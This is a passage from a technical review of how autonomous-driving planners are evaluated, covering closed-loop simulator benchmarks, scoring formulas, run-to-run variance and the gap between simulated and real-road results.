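Developers can also let trained policies drive the other cars. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained by self-play, where one network drives every car in a simulated town and learns by trial and error. Among copies of itself, the policy drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions (collisions or road departures). Charraut and colleagues warn that this figure comes from familiar towns and opponents. Cars driven by the same network follow the same conventions, such as who goes first at a junction,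 so they avoid conflicts that would arise with other drivers.

The choice of traffic can decide which planner wins. Charraut and colleagues list these closed-loop scores on nuPlan:

| Planner | How it learned | Reactive traffic (IDM) | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitating human drivers | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| PlanTF | Imitating human drivers | 76.1 | 84.6 |
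| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 92.8 |

OpenGigaflow scores nine points higher than Diffusion Planner when the other cars react to it, but two points lower in log replay, where they don't. A likely reason is that OpenGigaflow trained among cars that respond to it, while imitation planners such as Diffusion Planner trained on recordings similar to those used in log replay.

### A good path, badly driven

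The controller in step 4 usually minimises the sum of the squared distance from the planned path and the squared effort of steering and braking. It can only follow a path that a car could drive, and many planned paths are undrivable in ways that barely affect displacement error.

Suppose a plan has six waypoints half a second apart and one in the middle is 35 centimetres too far forward. The average error is about 6 centimetres, which would be an excellent result on nuScenes. But to pass through all the points on time, the car would have to change its acceleration at 8.4 m/s³, just over HUGSIM's comfort limit of 8.37.

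In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues looked for such faults in the plans of VaVAM, a policy built on a video-generating network (*VaViM and VaVAM*, 2025). In 34 HUGSIM scenes, 44% of VaVAM's planned waypoints broke at least one motion limit, mostly in the middle of the plan. The last waypoint was fairly reliable. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human's path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives.

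Their remedy, called ECO, keeps the last waypoint and the car's most recent real positions fixed. It moves the waypoints in between so as to minimise

3·S + 8·C + 0.05·D,

where S is large if speed or heading changes abruptly, C is large for sharp turns, and D measures how far the path has moved from the original plan. The calculation takes about 21 milliseconds and needs no training. It reduced the share of steps in which the controller hit its steering-rate limit from 20.1% to 12.9%.

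ECO with VaVAM won the HUGSIM driving challenge. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026) defines HUGSIM's HD-Score as the share of the route completed, multiplied by a score for collisions, road limits, time to collision and comfort, averaged over the drive. The AlpaSim scores in the table depend on progress, collisions and staying near the route. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Simulator and controller | Policy | Score without ECO | Score with ECO |
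|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM, default | VaVAM | 18.1 | 31.0 |
| HUGSIM, default | UniAD | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| HUGSIM, default | LTF | 17.9 | 20.7 |
| HUGSIM, default | VAD | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| HUGSIM, default | DrivoR | 34.6 | 36.2 |
| AlpaSim, nonlinear | VaVAM | 11.0 | 24.5 |
| AlpaSim, linear | VaVAM | 32.8 | 39.2 |
| AlpaSim, nonlinear | DiffusionDrive | 28.9 | 35.2 |

Part of VaVAM's gain on HUGSIM comes from comfort, where its sub-score rose from 14 to 97, but VaVAM also improved on AlpaSim, whose score has no comfort term. The two AlpaSim rows for VaVAM show a more serious problem for comparing policies. Replacing the controller, without changing the policy or its plans, raised the score from 11.0 to 32.8, a larger gain than ECO gave with either controller.

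ECO cannot add a stop that the policy did not plan. It raised VaVAM's HD-Score by 36 points on HUGSIM's easy scenes but by only 1 to 3 points on the hard and extreme ones, where other cars may try to cause a collision.

Gao and colleagues tested how much their score depended on the code that processes the policy's plans before they reach the controller. Their policy scored 0.908 with this code and 0.785 without it. The competition organisers' baseline scored 0.774 without such code, so the two policies performed about the same on raw plans. The most valuable part of the code slows the car for the vehicle ahead. Removing that rule increased the number of scenes with at-fault front collisions from 15 to 76 out of 433. A closed-loop score therefore reflects the policy together with the code and controller that carry out its plans, and a fair comparison of two policies has to report which code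 and controller each one used.

### Ordinary drives and staged near-crashes

Most closed-loop scenes come from ordinary logs, so the average score mainly reflects ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues' policy averaged 0.907, but it scored 0.96 when following a lane in town or cruising on a motorway and 0.72 in left turns. The 80 scenes with turns accounted for half of the points it lost.

Emergencies are rarer still, and NeuroNCAP stages them. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 drives from nuScenes and fitted a radiance field to each. They removed all the moving road users and put one vehicle back on a collision course, so that the ego vehicle would hit it after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. There are three kinds of scene:

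- **Stationary:** a vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane. Braking or steering avoids it.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the crash, so the policy has to steer.
- **Side:** a vehicle crosses from the side. The policy can brake, or steer slightly and pass it.

Each scene runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, direction and speed. A run without a collision earns 5 points. Otherwise it earns

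4 · max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r),

where v_i is the speed of the impact and v_r the speed it would have had if the policy had done nothing. Halving the impact speed earns 2 points.

On the recorded versions of these 14 drives, fewer than 0.3% of UniAD's and VAD's plans collided within three seconds. In the staged scenes, they crashed most of the time. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The collision-avoidance step, described earlier, pushes UniAD's planned path away from other road users. Ljungbergh and colleagues added a similar step to VAD.

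| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's own plan | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD with collision-avoidance step | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, network's own plan | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with collision-avoidance step | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Simple rule: brake for anything close ahead | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |

The crashes came from UniAD's planner, not from poor images. UniAD detected the stationary vehicle in 97% of cases when it was 5 to 15 metres away, and the simple rule in the last row avoided nine out of ten stationary vehicles using UniAD's detections. The planner crashed despite having the same detections, probably because its training data contained no near-crashes.

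The collision-avoidance step helped most with stationary vehicles. It sometimes made matters worse because it moves each waypoint separately. In one frontal scene, it pushed some waypoints to the far side of the oncoming vehicle, so the car steered into that vehicle and accelerated.

The points depend only on collisions and the scenes contain no pedestrians, so a policy that swerves onto what would be a crowded pavement still earns the full 5. The other vehicle also never brakes or swerves. Ljungbergh and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. Its crash rates don't measure how often a policy would crash in ordinary traffic, where such situations are rare.

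Later policies have improved on these results but have not solved the problem. VaVAM scored 2.38 in the frontal scenes, compared with 1.44 for VAD with the collision-avoidance step. Even if all of VaVAM's points came from collision-free runs, it would have avoided fewer than half of the crashes.

### Turning a drive into a number

CARLA's Driving Score averages over n routes:

DS = (1/n) Σ RC_i · Π p_j.

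RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and each infraction on the route contributes a factor p_j. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly.

A policy that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A policy that commits no infractions but stops at 60% of the route scores 60. Whether the second policy deserves the higher score depends on why it stopped, because a robotaxi that stops for good in the middle of a junction is not safe.

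Because the factors multiply, long routes distort the score. A policy that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 60 on a one-kilometre route. On a ten-kilometre route, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it drives to the end, but 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, about 12 times as much, if it stops after two kilometres. Bench2Drive reduces this effect by using short routes. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction.

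The rules around the formula matter as well. Under the CARLA rules, every episode of slow driving costs a factor of 0.70. Bench2Drive's own rules report speed as a separate figure and allow more time for the route. Wang and colleagues collected results for the same planners under both sets of rules:

| Planner | CARLA rules | Bench2Drive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
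| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |

The increase is about eight points for Hydra-NeXt and UniAD but only three for VAD, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. VAD scores higher than UniAD under the CARLA rules and lower under Bench2Drive's, though gaps this small could be due to chance.

HUGSIM has the same problem. *Argus* lists three protocols in use, with 436, 345 and 88 scenes. The Xiaomi planner's HD-Score of 46.6 comes from the 345-scene version and Gao and colleagues' 46.0 from the 436-scene version, so we can't tell from these scores which planner drove better. One of the protocols also uses a different HD-Score, which grades the path the car drove.

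AlpaSim's competition uses a stricter rule than CARLA. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays four metres or more from the corridor around its route. Otherwise the score is min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the distance the car covered divided by the distance the human covered. The table shows three drives scored under both rules. It assumes that the human finished the whole route, and AlpaSim's scores are multiplied by 100.

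| Drive | Driving Score | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes, but hits one vehicle and is at fault | 60 | 0 |
| Finishes, but runs a red light and hits nobody | 70 | 100 |
| Stops without fault at 60% of the route | 60 | 75 |

AlpaSim does not penalize running a red light, and policies trained for the competition reflect this. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an entry that chooses one of 8,192 stored paths based on collisions, road limits, progress and similarity to human driving. They acknowledge that it can drive through a red light because its planning labels don't cover traffic lights.

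### How much of a difference is chance

The same policy can score differently on the same routes because some policies use random numbers to generate each plan and some simulated drivers behave randomly. Scores also vary between training runs, since two networks trained from different random starting points drive differently. On a set of long CARLA routes, OpenGigaflow scored 61 with a spread of 5 points between training runs, and an older planner, Roach, scored 22 with a spread of 14.

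If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two policies, each policy needs about

n = 16 σ² / d²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. With a spread of 5 points, a difference of 10 points takes 4 runs, a difference of 5 points takes 16, and a difference of 2 points takes 100. These numbers are slightly low when n is small. Papers often claim improvements of a point or two from a single run, which at this spread is no evidence at all.

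Scores vary less between runs when a benchmark has many scenes. Zhang and colleagues ran each policy three times over 185 HUGSIM scenes, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 1.1 points. ECO's gain of 1.7 points for VAD is about three standard errors, which is only just convincing with three runs. Its gain of 12.9 points for VaVAM is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

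Repeating the same scenes doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenes. If two policies each have an underlying pass rate of 90%, their results on 433 independently chosen scenes can easily differ by 4 percentage points by chance. Running both policies on the same scenes and comparing them scene by scene reduces this uncertainty, because hard scenes are hard for both. Gao and colleagues did this and calculated that they could trust a difference only if it was at least 3.4 points with one trained network per version, or 2.0 points with three. By that standard, half of the twelve changes in their main comparison had no measurable effect, including several they had expected to matter.

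### The 2026 AlpaSim challenge

KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab designed their competition to remove some of these problems. Every policy drives in the same simulator, on thousands of hidden scenes from the United States, six European countries and three Asian countries. Teams submit their policy as a software package and the organisers run it, so nobody can tune a policy on the test scenes. One track uses NVIDIA's PhysicalAI data and the other uses nuPlan. Both have the 16-gigabyte memory limit and the target of ten plans a second mentioned earlier.

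The ranking uses a Policy Capability Score because a plain average would depend on how many easy scenes the organisers included. The score comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each student.

Gao and colleagues' policy finished third on the PhysicalAI track with a capability score of 2,497. Their local tests help put that score in context. They ran six other planners on their 433 development scenes and, without further training, on HUGSIM. They used their own speed code with Openpilot and ran the others as released.

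| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero | HD-Score on HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' policy | Yes | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 |
| Organisers' baseline | Yes | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 |
| openpilot | No | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 |
| DrivoR | No | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | No | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 |
| UniAD | No | 0.119 | 349 | 0.327 |

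The two policies that had trained in AlpaSim scored far higher there than the others. WA-JEPA scored about a third as much as the leader in AlpaSim, but it matched both policies on HUGSIM. Some of the gap in AlpaSim therefore reflects familiarity with the simulator, its images and its controller. Gao and colleagues make the same point about the planners that had not trained there.

Training in closed loop also changed how the policies failed. Policies trained without it left the road or their route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as they ran into something ahead, while those trained with it had both kinds of failure about equally often. About half of the remaining failures in Gao and colleagues' policy were collisions with other traffic, such as oncoming or crossing cars in left turns. In log replay those cars never brake in response to the policy's car, so some of these crashes might not have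 happened on a real road. Others might have been worse, since a car that arrives two seconds before the human did is taking risks with traffic it has not waited for.

### Planners that outscore the human

On nuPlan, the usual reference is the human's own recorded drive, replayed in the simulator and scored the same way as a planner. In September 2026, *DriveZero* reported a planner called DriveRL that beats this reference on all three of the usual test sets. DriveRL receives a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of images. It learned by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once, without imitating human driving. In the version below, it also tests up to 64 possible actions at each step in short simulations and changes its choice if another action scores clearly better.

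| Scenes | Traffic | Human's recorded drive | IDM | PDM-Closed | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Log replay | 93.5 | 75.6 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 80.3 | 77.3 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| Test14-random | Log replay | 94.0 | 70.4 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 75.9 | 74.4 | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| Test14-hard | Log replay | 86.0 | 56.2 | 65.1 | 91.1 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.8 | 62.3 | 75.2 | 89.2 |

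The rows for reactive traffic are not evidence of superhuman driving. The recorded human drive follows the same path in both kinds of traffic, but it scores 13 to 18 points lower when the other cars react, because the recorded human can't respond to their changed behavior. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from 2023, beats the recorded drive by 6 to 16 points. Scores also depend on details of the set-up. *TerraZero* (2026), a report on another self-play planner, gives the recorded drive 82.05 on Val14 with reactive traffic, almost two points more than *DriveZero* does.

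With log replay, the recorded human meets the same traffic as in the original drive, so the comparison is fairer. DriveRL leads by about two points on the ordinary scenes and five on the hard ones. However, the human drivers presumably got through these scenes without crashing, so they must have lost most of their points to rules about speed, progress and comfort, or to errors in the labels and path tracking. DriveRL was trained on a reward built from collisions, traffic rules, comfort and reaching a goal, which resembles the score, so it can gain points that a human driver has no reason to care about.

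The same report's camera-based planner scored higher than the human on NAVSIM, with a PDM Score of 95.3 against 94.8. As expected from the formula, it did so by driving farther, and it scored worse than the human on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision.

*DriveZero* also contains a more direct sign that the nuPlan score no longer measures what matters. The team trained a version of DriveRL in traffic where some of the other cars ran the same policy, because real drivers respond in ways that IDM vehicles do not. This self-play version scored only slightly higher on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the benchmark's reactive cars all following IDM. The team still uses the self-play version for driving on real roads.

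## Measuring the gap between the simulator and the road

Xiaomi's team doubted that real drivers respond like IDM vehicles. To check whether they do, developers have to compare the simulator with the road. The difference between a policy's results in simulation and on the road is called the sim-to-real gap.

The gap can mislead developers in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes false confidence, when a simulator is easier than the road and hides failures, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen on the road. False confidence can get people hurt, while false alarms waste engineers' time and may lead a team to drop a good policy.

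The same review covers 235 studies of the gap. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or what a perception program detected in it, and 96 compared speeds, paths or similar behaviour. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported a pass rate or how often the driver had to take over. Researchers therefore know much more about whether simulated images resemble real ones than about whether passing in the simulator predicts passing on the road.

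### Measuring each part of the gap alone

| Part of the gap | Example | How to measure it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The simulator draws a lane marking in the wrong place | Run the policy on real and rendered images of the same recorded moments and compare its plans |
| Vehicle dynamics and delay | The real brakes respond later than the simulated ones | Feed the recorded steering and braking commands to the vehicle model and compare its path with the car's |
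| Behaviour of other road users | Simulated drivers always make room | Keep the ego vehicle on its recorded path, let the simulated traffic drive, and compare it with the recorded traffic |
| Which situations are included | The simulator has no parked cars beside the road | Compare how often each kind of situation occurs in the test scenes and on the road |

Researchers have studied images the most. In the review, 84 studies dealt only with sensing, 21 only with how the vehicle responds to commands, and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. The image test, which Yang and colleagues used on UniSim, works only on the recorded path.

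A small error in the vehicle model can turn a near miss in the simulator into a crash on the road. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops four metres further on. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences that matter, including the distance between the axles, the steering ratio and the grip of the tyres. The team trained a policy in CARLA, where its outputs worked directly as steering and pedal commands, for use in a full-size electric Ford van. The same commands would have moved the van differently, so they converted the outputs into physical quantities and calibrated these for the van, which took about 30 minutes. The van then followed other cars, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs, although the team presents this only as a proof of concept.

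The traffic test shows whether simulated drivers respond to the human's driving as the real drivers did. A mismatch isn't always an error, because another real driver might also have behaved differently. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing typical speeds and gaps between vehicles over many drives, but these averages leave out reactions to manoeuvres that no recorded driver made.

Reweighting the results corrects for test scenes that contain the right kinds of situation in the wrong proportions. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of turns and 1% of other scenes. If turns make up 20% of the test scenes, it fails 2.8% of the time in the test. If they make up only 5% of situations on the road, reweighting gives an expected failure rate there of 1.45%. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of situation that the simulator doesn't contain.

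Another way to separate the parts is to replace them one at a time with real ones. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small vehicle that had a camera and lidar. The vehicle drove indoors, under two different driving systems, and the study compared four set-ups:

- **Software-in-the-loop:** everything except the driving software is simulated.
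- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real vehicle moves, but its surroundings are simulated.
- **Mixed reality:** the real vehicle drives in a real place with some virtual objects added.
- **Real-world test:** everything is real.

If a controller drives differently in software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the vehicle model is probably the cause, since the surroundings are simulated in both. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a similar test, in which a full-size truck drives on a closed track while its software reacts to simulated traffic. The brakes, tyres and delays are real, and nobody is in danger if the truck misjudges a virtual car. The traffic is still only as realistic as the simulator makes it.

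The separate measurements don't add up to the whole gap, because the parts affect each other. As Huang and colleagues point out, a policy gives worse commands when it sees unfamiliar images, and a vehicle that responds differently then distorts those commands further. In a reconstructed scene, the resulting drift also moves the cameras to places where the images are less accurate.

### Driving the same scene twice

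Paired testing measures the combined effect:

1. A car or truck drives a route under the control of the policy, with a safety driver on board. Engineers record the sensor data, the vehicle's motion and the other road users.
2. They rebuild the scenes in the simulator, including the weather, the light and the traffic.
3. The simulator replays the first moments of each scene and then lets the software drive. In *Sim2Val* (2025), for instance, two seconds of replay precede eight seconds of closed-loop driving.
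4. The engineers run exactly the same version of the software as on the road, and repeat each run several times if the results vary.
5. They compare the paths, the decisions (such as whether the car gave way or changed lanes) and the outcomes (such as collisions).

Repeated drives on the same road show how much a system's path varies even without a simulator. If the same software takes paths 20 centimetres apart on two real drives, a simulated path 20 centimetres from the real one is as good as can be expected. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a test in which one driving system drove three times on the road, three times in an ordinary simulator, and three times in the simulator with images from Gaussian splatting. The test compared completed drives, time spent outside the lane corridor, jerky steering, and the Fréchet distance, which is the largest separation between two paths after matching them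 from start to finish as closely as possible. With the splatted images, the paths were closer to the real ones and the steering was steadier than in the ordinary simulator. Three runs per set-up are enough to show a large difference but not to estimate how often the system fails.

Decisions and outcomes need to be compared separately from paths, because they can differ even when the paths are close. A car that stops 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian and one that hits the pedestrian at walking pace follow almost the same path. But a car that sets off from a junction two seconds later in the simulator may be 20 metres behind the real car, with no effect on safety.

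A safety driver also limits what a developer can learn from a pair of simulated and real drives. When the driver takes over, the road test ends, and no one knows whether the policy would have recovered. The simulated drive continues until the policy crashes or recovers. The developer can then check whether both drives became dangerous, but not whether both would have ended in a collision.

### Three standards of agreement

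A simulator can agree with the road in one respect and fail in another. Suppose a policy drives 100 paired scenes with these results:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 82 | 8 |
| **Fails in the simulator** | 8 | 2 |

The simulator and the road give the same absolute result, a 10% failure rate. But the simulator reproduces only two of the ten real failures, about what chance would produce. The other eight are cases of false confidence, and another eight scenes are false alarms. An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would mostly work on the wrong scenes.

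Urtasun (2025) points out in *Simulator realism* that developers who compare only overall statistics, such as the number of hard brakes, can miss different faults that produce the same totals. A truck might brake hard in the simulator because it wrongly detects pedestrians in a crowd, and on the highway because it mistakes pieces of tyre for something dangerous.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly while getting every failure rate wrong. If three policies fail in 2, 4 and 6% of simulated drives and in 10, 20 and 30% of road drives, the simulator understates the risk fivefold but still shows which policy is best. A correct ranking is enough for teams that only want to know whether a change helped. Teams looking for bugs need the simulator to reproduce the failures that happen in real driving, and teams claiming that a car is safe enough for the road need simulated failure rates that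 match the real ones, or a reliable way to correct them.

Testing whether the simulator reproduces the failures seen on the road takes the most road driving, because failures are rare. If a policy fails on 2% of drives, 200 paired drives contain about four road failures. If the simulator reproduces three of them, that is poor evidence that it would reproduce three quarters of the next hundred failures.

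### A small vehicle on two short routes

*DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) tested how well success in simulation predicts success in the real world. Shen, Hsu and colleagues filmed a place under different lighting and fitted a radiance field to the video. The radiance field supplied the camera images, and a 3D surface extracted from it let a game engine detect collisions. They matched the simulated vehicle's camera height, camera angle, speed and turning to those of the real one, a small unmanned ground vehicle.

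The policies learned to steer by trial and error. One set trained on ordinary computer graphics, another on reconstructed images with fixed lighting, and a third on reconstructed images with changing lighting. Each policy then drove in a validation environment with conditions it had not trained on, and finally in the real location. A drive succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything.

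| Task | Training images | Success in training | Success in validation | Success on the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Computer graphics | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Straight road | Reconstructed, fixed lighting | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Straight road | Reconstructed, changing lighting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Right turn | Computer graphics | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Right turn | Reconstructed, fixed lighting | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
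| Right turn | Reconstructed, changing lighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Policies that scored higher in validation never did worse on the real vehicle than those that scored lower. Every policy that scored below 0.6 in validation failed completely on the real vehicle. The three policies that worked on the real vehicle succeeded 17 to 28 percentage points less often than in validation, so even a perfect validation score did not guarantee a perfect drive. Success in the training scenes was not a reliable predictor, since one policy scored 1.00 in them and failed every real attempt.

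The threshold of 0.6 rests on only three results. Two come from policies that were both trained and validated in computer graphics, so only one low score came from the reconstructed scene. With ten runs per figure, a success rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.83 does not show which policy is better. The routes also had no traffic. Shen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to vibrations that shifted the camera and to wheel slip, which are faults in the images and the vehicle model.

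### Overtaking with a full-size car

*Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (Wang, Amini and colleagues at MIT, 2021) tested a driving policy on a full-size Lexus. The policy had learned to steer past another car and return to its lane only in simulation. The simulator took photographs from about an hour of driving on rural roads, shifted them to new viewpoints using estimated depth, and drew the other car into them.

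| | Simulator, rural roads | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 63 |
| Trials with an intervention | 16.7% | 4.8% (3 trials) |
| Average closest distance to the other car | 0.24 m | About 1.1 m |

The policy seems to have driven better on the road than in the simulator, but the two columns count different events. An intervention meant that the two vehicles touched in the simulator and that the safety driver took over on the road. The real car drove at about 15 km/h, half the speed at which the team had recorded the photographs, and it started right behind the other car and at the edge of the road, a starting position the team considered harder. The experiment shows that a policy trained only in this simulator can overtake a real car. It was not a paired test and doesn't measure how closely the simulated failure rate matches the real one. The team also ran only one kind of policy,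 so it couldn't check whether the simulator and the road rank policies the same way.

All three failures on the road happened when the car overtook from the right. The team suspected that the camera had turned slightly on its mount since they calibrated it for the simulator. A turn of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object five metres ahead by about nine centimetres. If failures were equally likely on both sides, all three would fall on the same side about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a difference. However, the closest distance also averaged only 0.74 metres when the car overtook from the right, compared with 1.41 metres from the left.

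In one of these trials, the car passed the other vehicle and cut back in too early. At low speed, the other vehicle stayed out of the camera's view for longer than the network's memory lasted. The lower speed made the test safer for the people in the car but also created a situation that the policy couldn't handle.

### Failures that only the road revealed

*Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023) shows the effect of situations missing from the simulator. Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues at the German supplier Bosch trained a planner for roundabouts in a very simple simulator. The planner received a map and a list of detected vehicles, drawn as a grid seen from above, so unrealistic images could not have caused any of its failures.

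On the road, the planner had trouble with cars in a nearby car park, because the simulator had no vehicles off the road, and with vehicles of different sizes. Neither fault had appeared in any simulated test. The team added standing vehicles at random places beside the simulated road and varied the length of simulated vehicles between four and six metres and their width between one and three. Random positions worked well enough that the team did not need to copy those of real parked cars from recordings. After several rounds of such changes, the test car completed more than nine in ten drives safely in ordinary traffic, and about nine in ten without intervention when the team staged encounters with other cars.

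The mix of test scenes also determines whether a fault is noticeable. When the team trained without scenes in which a vehicle blocks the lane for no obvious reason, collisions rose from 14% to 70% in such scenes, but only from 7% to 11% in random traffic with parked cars.

An automatic search based on simulated driving also wrongly suggested that a grid four times coarser would be good enough. In the car, a finer grid gave a smoother ride and a more comfortable distance to the vehicle ahead. Stoll and colleagues conclude that a simple simulator can be a good enough stand-in for the road if developers compare the two regularly and extend the simulator whenever they find a difference. They tested a single kind of planner on a drive around one German town, so the nine-in-ten figure is weak evidence about other places.

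### What companies publish

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, gives the most specific figure of any developer. Urtasun, its chief executive, reports that paired tests of the company's simulator gave a realism score of 99.7%, where

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

The distance is between the paths that the same software drove on the road and in the simulator. Her article gives scores from 99.0% to 99.8% for five example drives, which include lane changes, merging traffic and a highway exit.

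The article does not define what the distance is relative to. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports Urtasun as saying that for a truck moving at 30 metres per second, the simulator can be accurate to within 10 centimetres, which is 0.3% of the distance covered in one second. If the score divided the error by the length of the whole drive, a 0.3% error over 20 seconds at this speed would be 1.8 metres, about half a lane's width.

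If the score is calculated relative to the length of the whole drive, a serious difference could barely lower it. Suppose the real truck brakes at 3 m/s² for the last three seconds of that drive because it detects an obstacle that isn't there, and the simulated truck doesn't brake. The two end up 13.5 metres apart. Averaged over 20 seconds, the distance is only 0.68 metres, about 0.1% of the 600-metre drive, so the realism score is 99.9%. Urtasun names a simulator's failure to reproduce a false detection as a possible cause of different paths.

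The article also leaves out how many paired tests Waabi ran, how much the scores varied, and how many drives ended differently. None of the five examples is an emergency. The published evidence supports only the claim that, in ordinary highway driving, Waabi's software follows nearly the same path in the simulator and on the road. She goes further, calling the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, and Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's view that simulation can now prove the trucks safe without long road tests.

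Wayve has published less. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to the company's early studies, tests with its world model GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving results. EVMagz makes the weaker claim that simulated results in early internal tests match the road "more closely" than before. Neither article gives a correlation, the number of drives or a list of the policies tested. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project with British government funding that aims to find out whether generative world models can be used in formal safety evaluations.

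Waymo says that a variant of its world model that needs less compute can simulate longer scenes without losing realism, but it again supports this only with videos, so outsiders can judge only how the scenes look.

NVIDIA says that adding simulated drives from AlpaSim reduces the variance of real-world measurements by up to 83%, so a team needs fewer road tests for an equally precise estimate. This is good evidence that simulated and real results are correlated, at least in the best case. The simulated results could still be consistently wrong, because a simulator that always reported half as many hard brakes as occur on the road could reduce the variance just as much, with the road tests correcting the error.

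### When the simulator makes a good policy fail

A simulator can also make a good policy look bad, and this error is harder to notice because a crash in the simulator seems to be the policy's fault. In the AlpaSim comparison described earlier, four well-known planners that had never trained in that simulator scored zero in at least half the scenes, although three of them had PDM Scores of about 90 or more on NAVSIM. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores as much to the unfamiliar simulator as to the planners.

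The planners mostly failed by leaving the road or their route, possibly because they misinterpreted the images or because they had never learned to correct their own drift. Gao and colleagues tried to give each planner the cameras, timing and vehicle data it normally used, but they had to compute the camera views from the simulator's own views, which may have added errors.

The openpilot experiments suggest that strange images are not always the main cause of a low score. Training on human recordings, without any driving in the simulator, doubled the original model's score from 0.377 to 0.766, and five rounds of DAgger then raised it further. The network that processes the images stayed unchanged throughout, so it must have extracted enough information from the rendered images. The original openpilot lacked the ability to turn at junctions and follow a route. This evidence covers only one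 model, though, and the other four planners may have suffered more from the images.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to separate the two causes. They reconstructed nuScenes scenes with Gaussian splatting and found that each of three planners had very similar path errors on real and rendered images of the same moments. When they let UniAD drive in the simulator, its distance from the human's path grew much larger the further ahead they looked. In their presentation, they conclude that compounding error is "more significant" than the error from simulated sensors.

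This fits the theory of distribution shift. But Li and colleagues had found that VAD plans almost as well on nuScenes with blank images, so similar errors on real and rendered images don't show that the renderings are good. The first comparison also used only the recorded positions. The images were worse once UniAD had drifted, so rendering may have caused part of the growing error. Some of the error may also be harmless, as with the slower car in KE:SAI's example.

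The second half of the study gives better support. Lin and colleagues left the original planners unchanged and added two networks, one that corrects the planners' paths and one that picks the correction with the best expected outcome. Both were trained on drives in HUGSIM that deliberately left the recorded path. In 70 scenes, the average share of the route completed rose from 39% to 94% for UniAD and from 50% to 95% for VAD. The planners still received the same rendered images, so those images can't have been the main obstacle. The added networks may also have learned quirks of the simulator, and no road test checked whether the corrections would help a real car.

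A cleaner method is to train the policy on the simulator's images without letting it drive. For comparison, *OPTED* (2026), a study of training in AlpaSim, trained a policy this way on human drives re-rendered in the simulator. The policy got used to the images but did not practice correcting its own errors. An improvement from this step suggests that unfamiliar images were hurting the policy, and any further improvement from closed-loop training suggests that drift was too.

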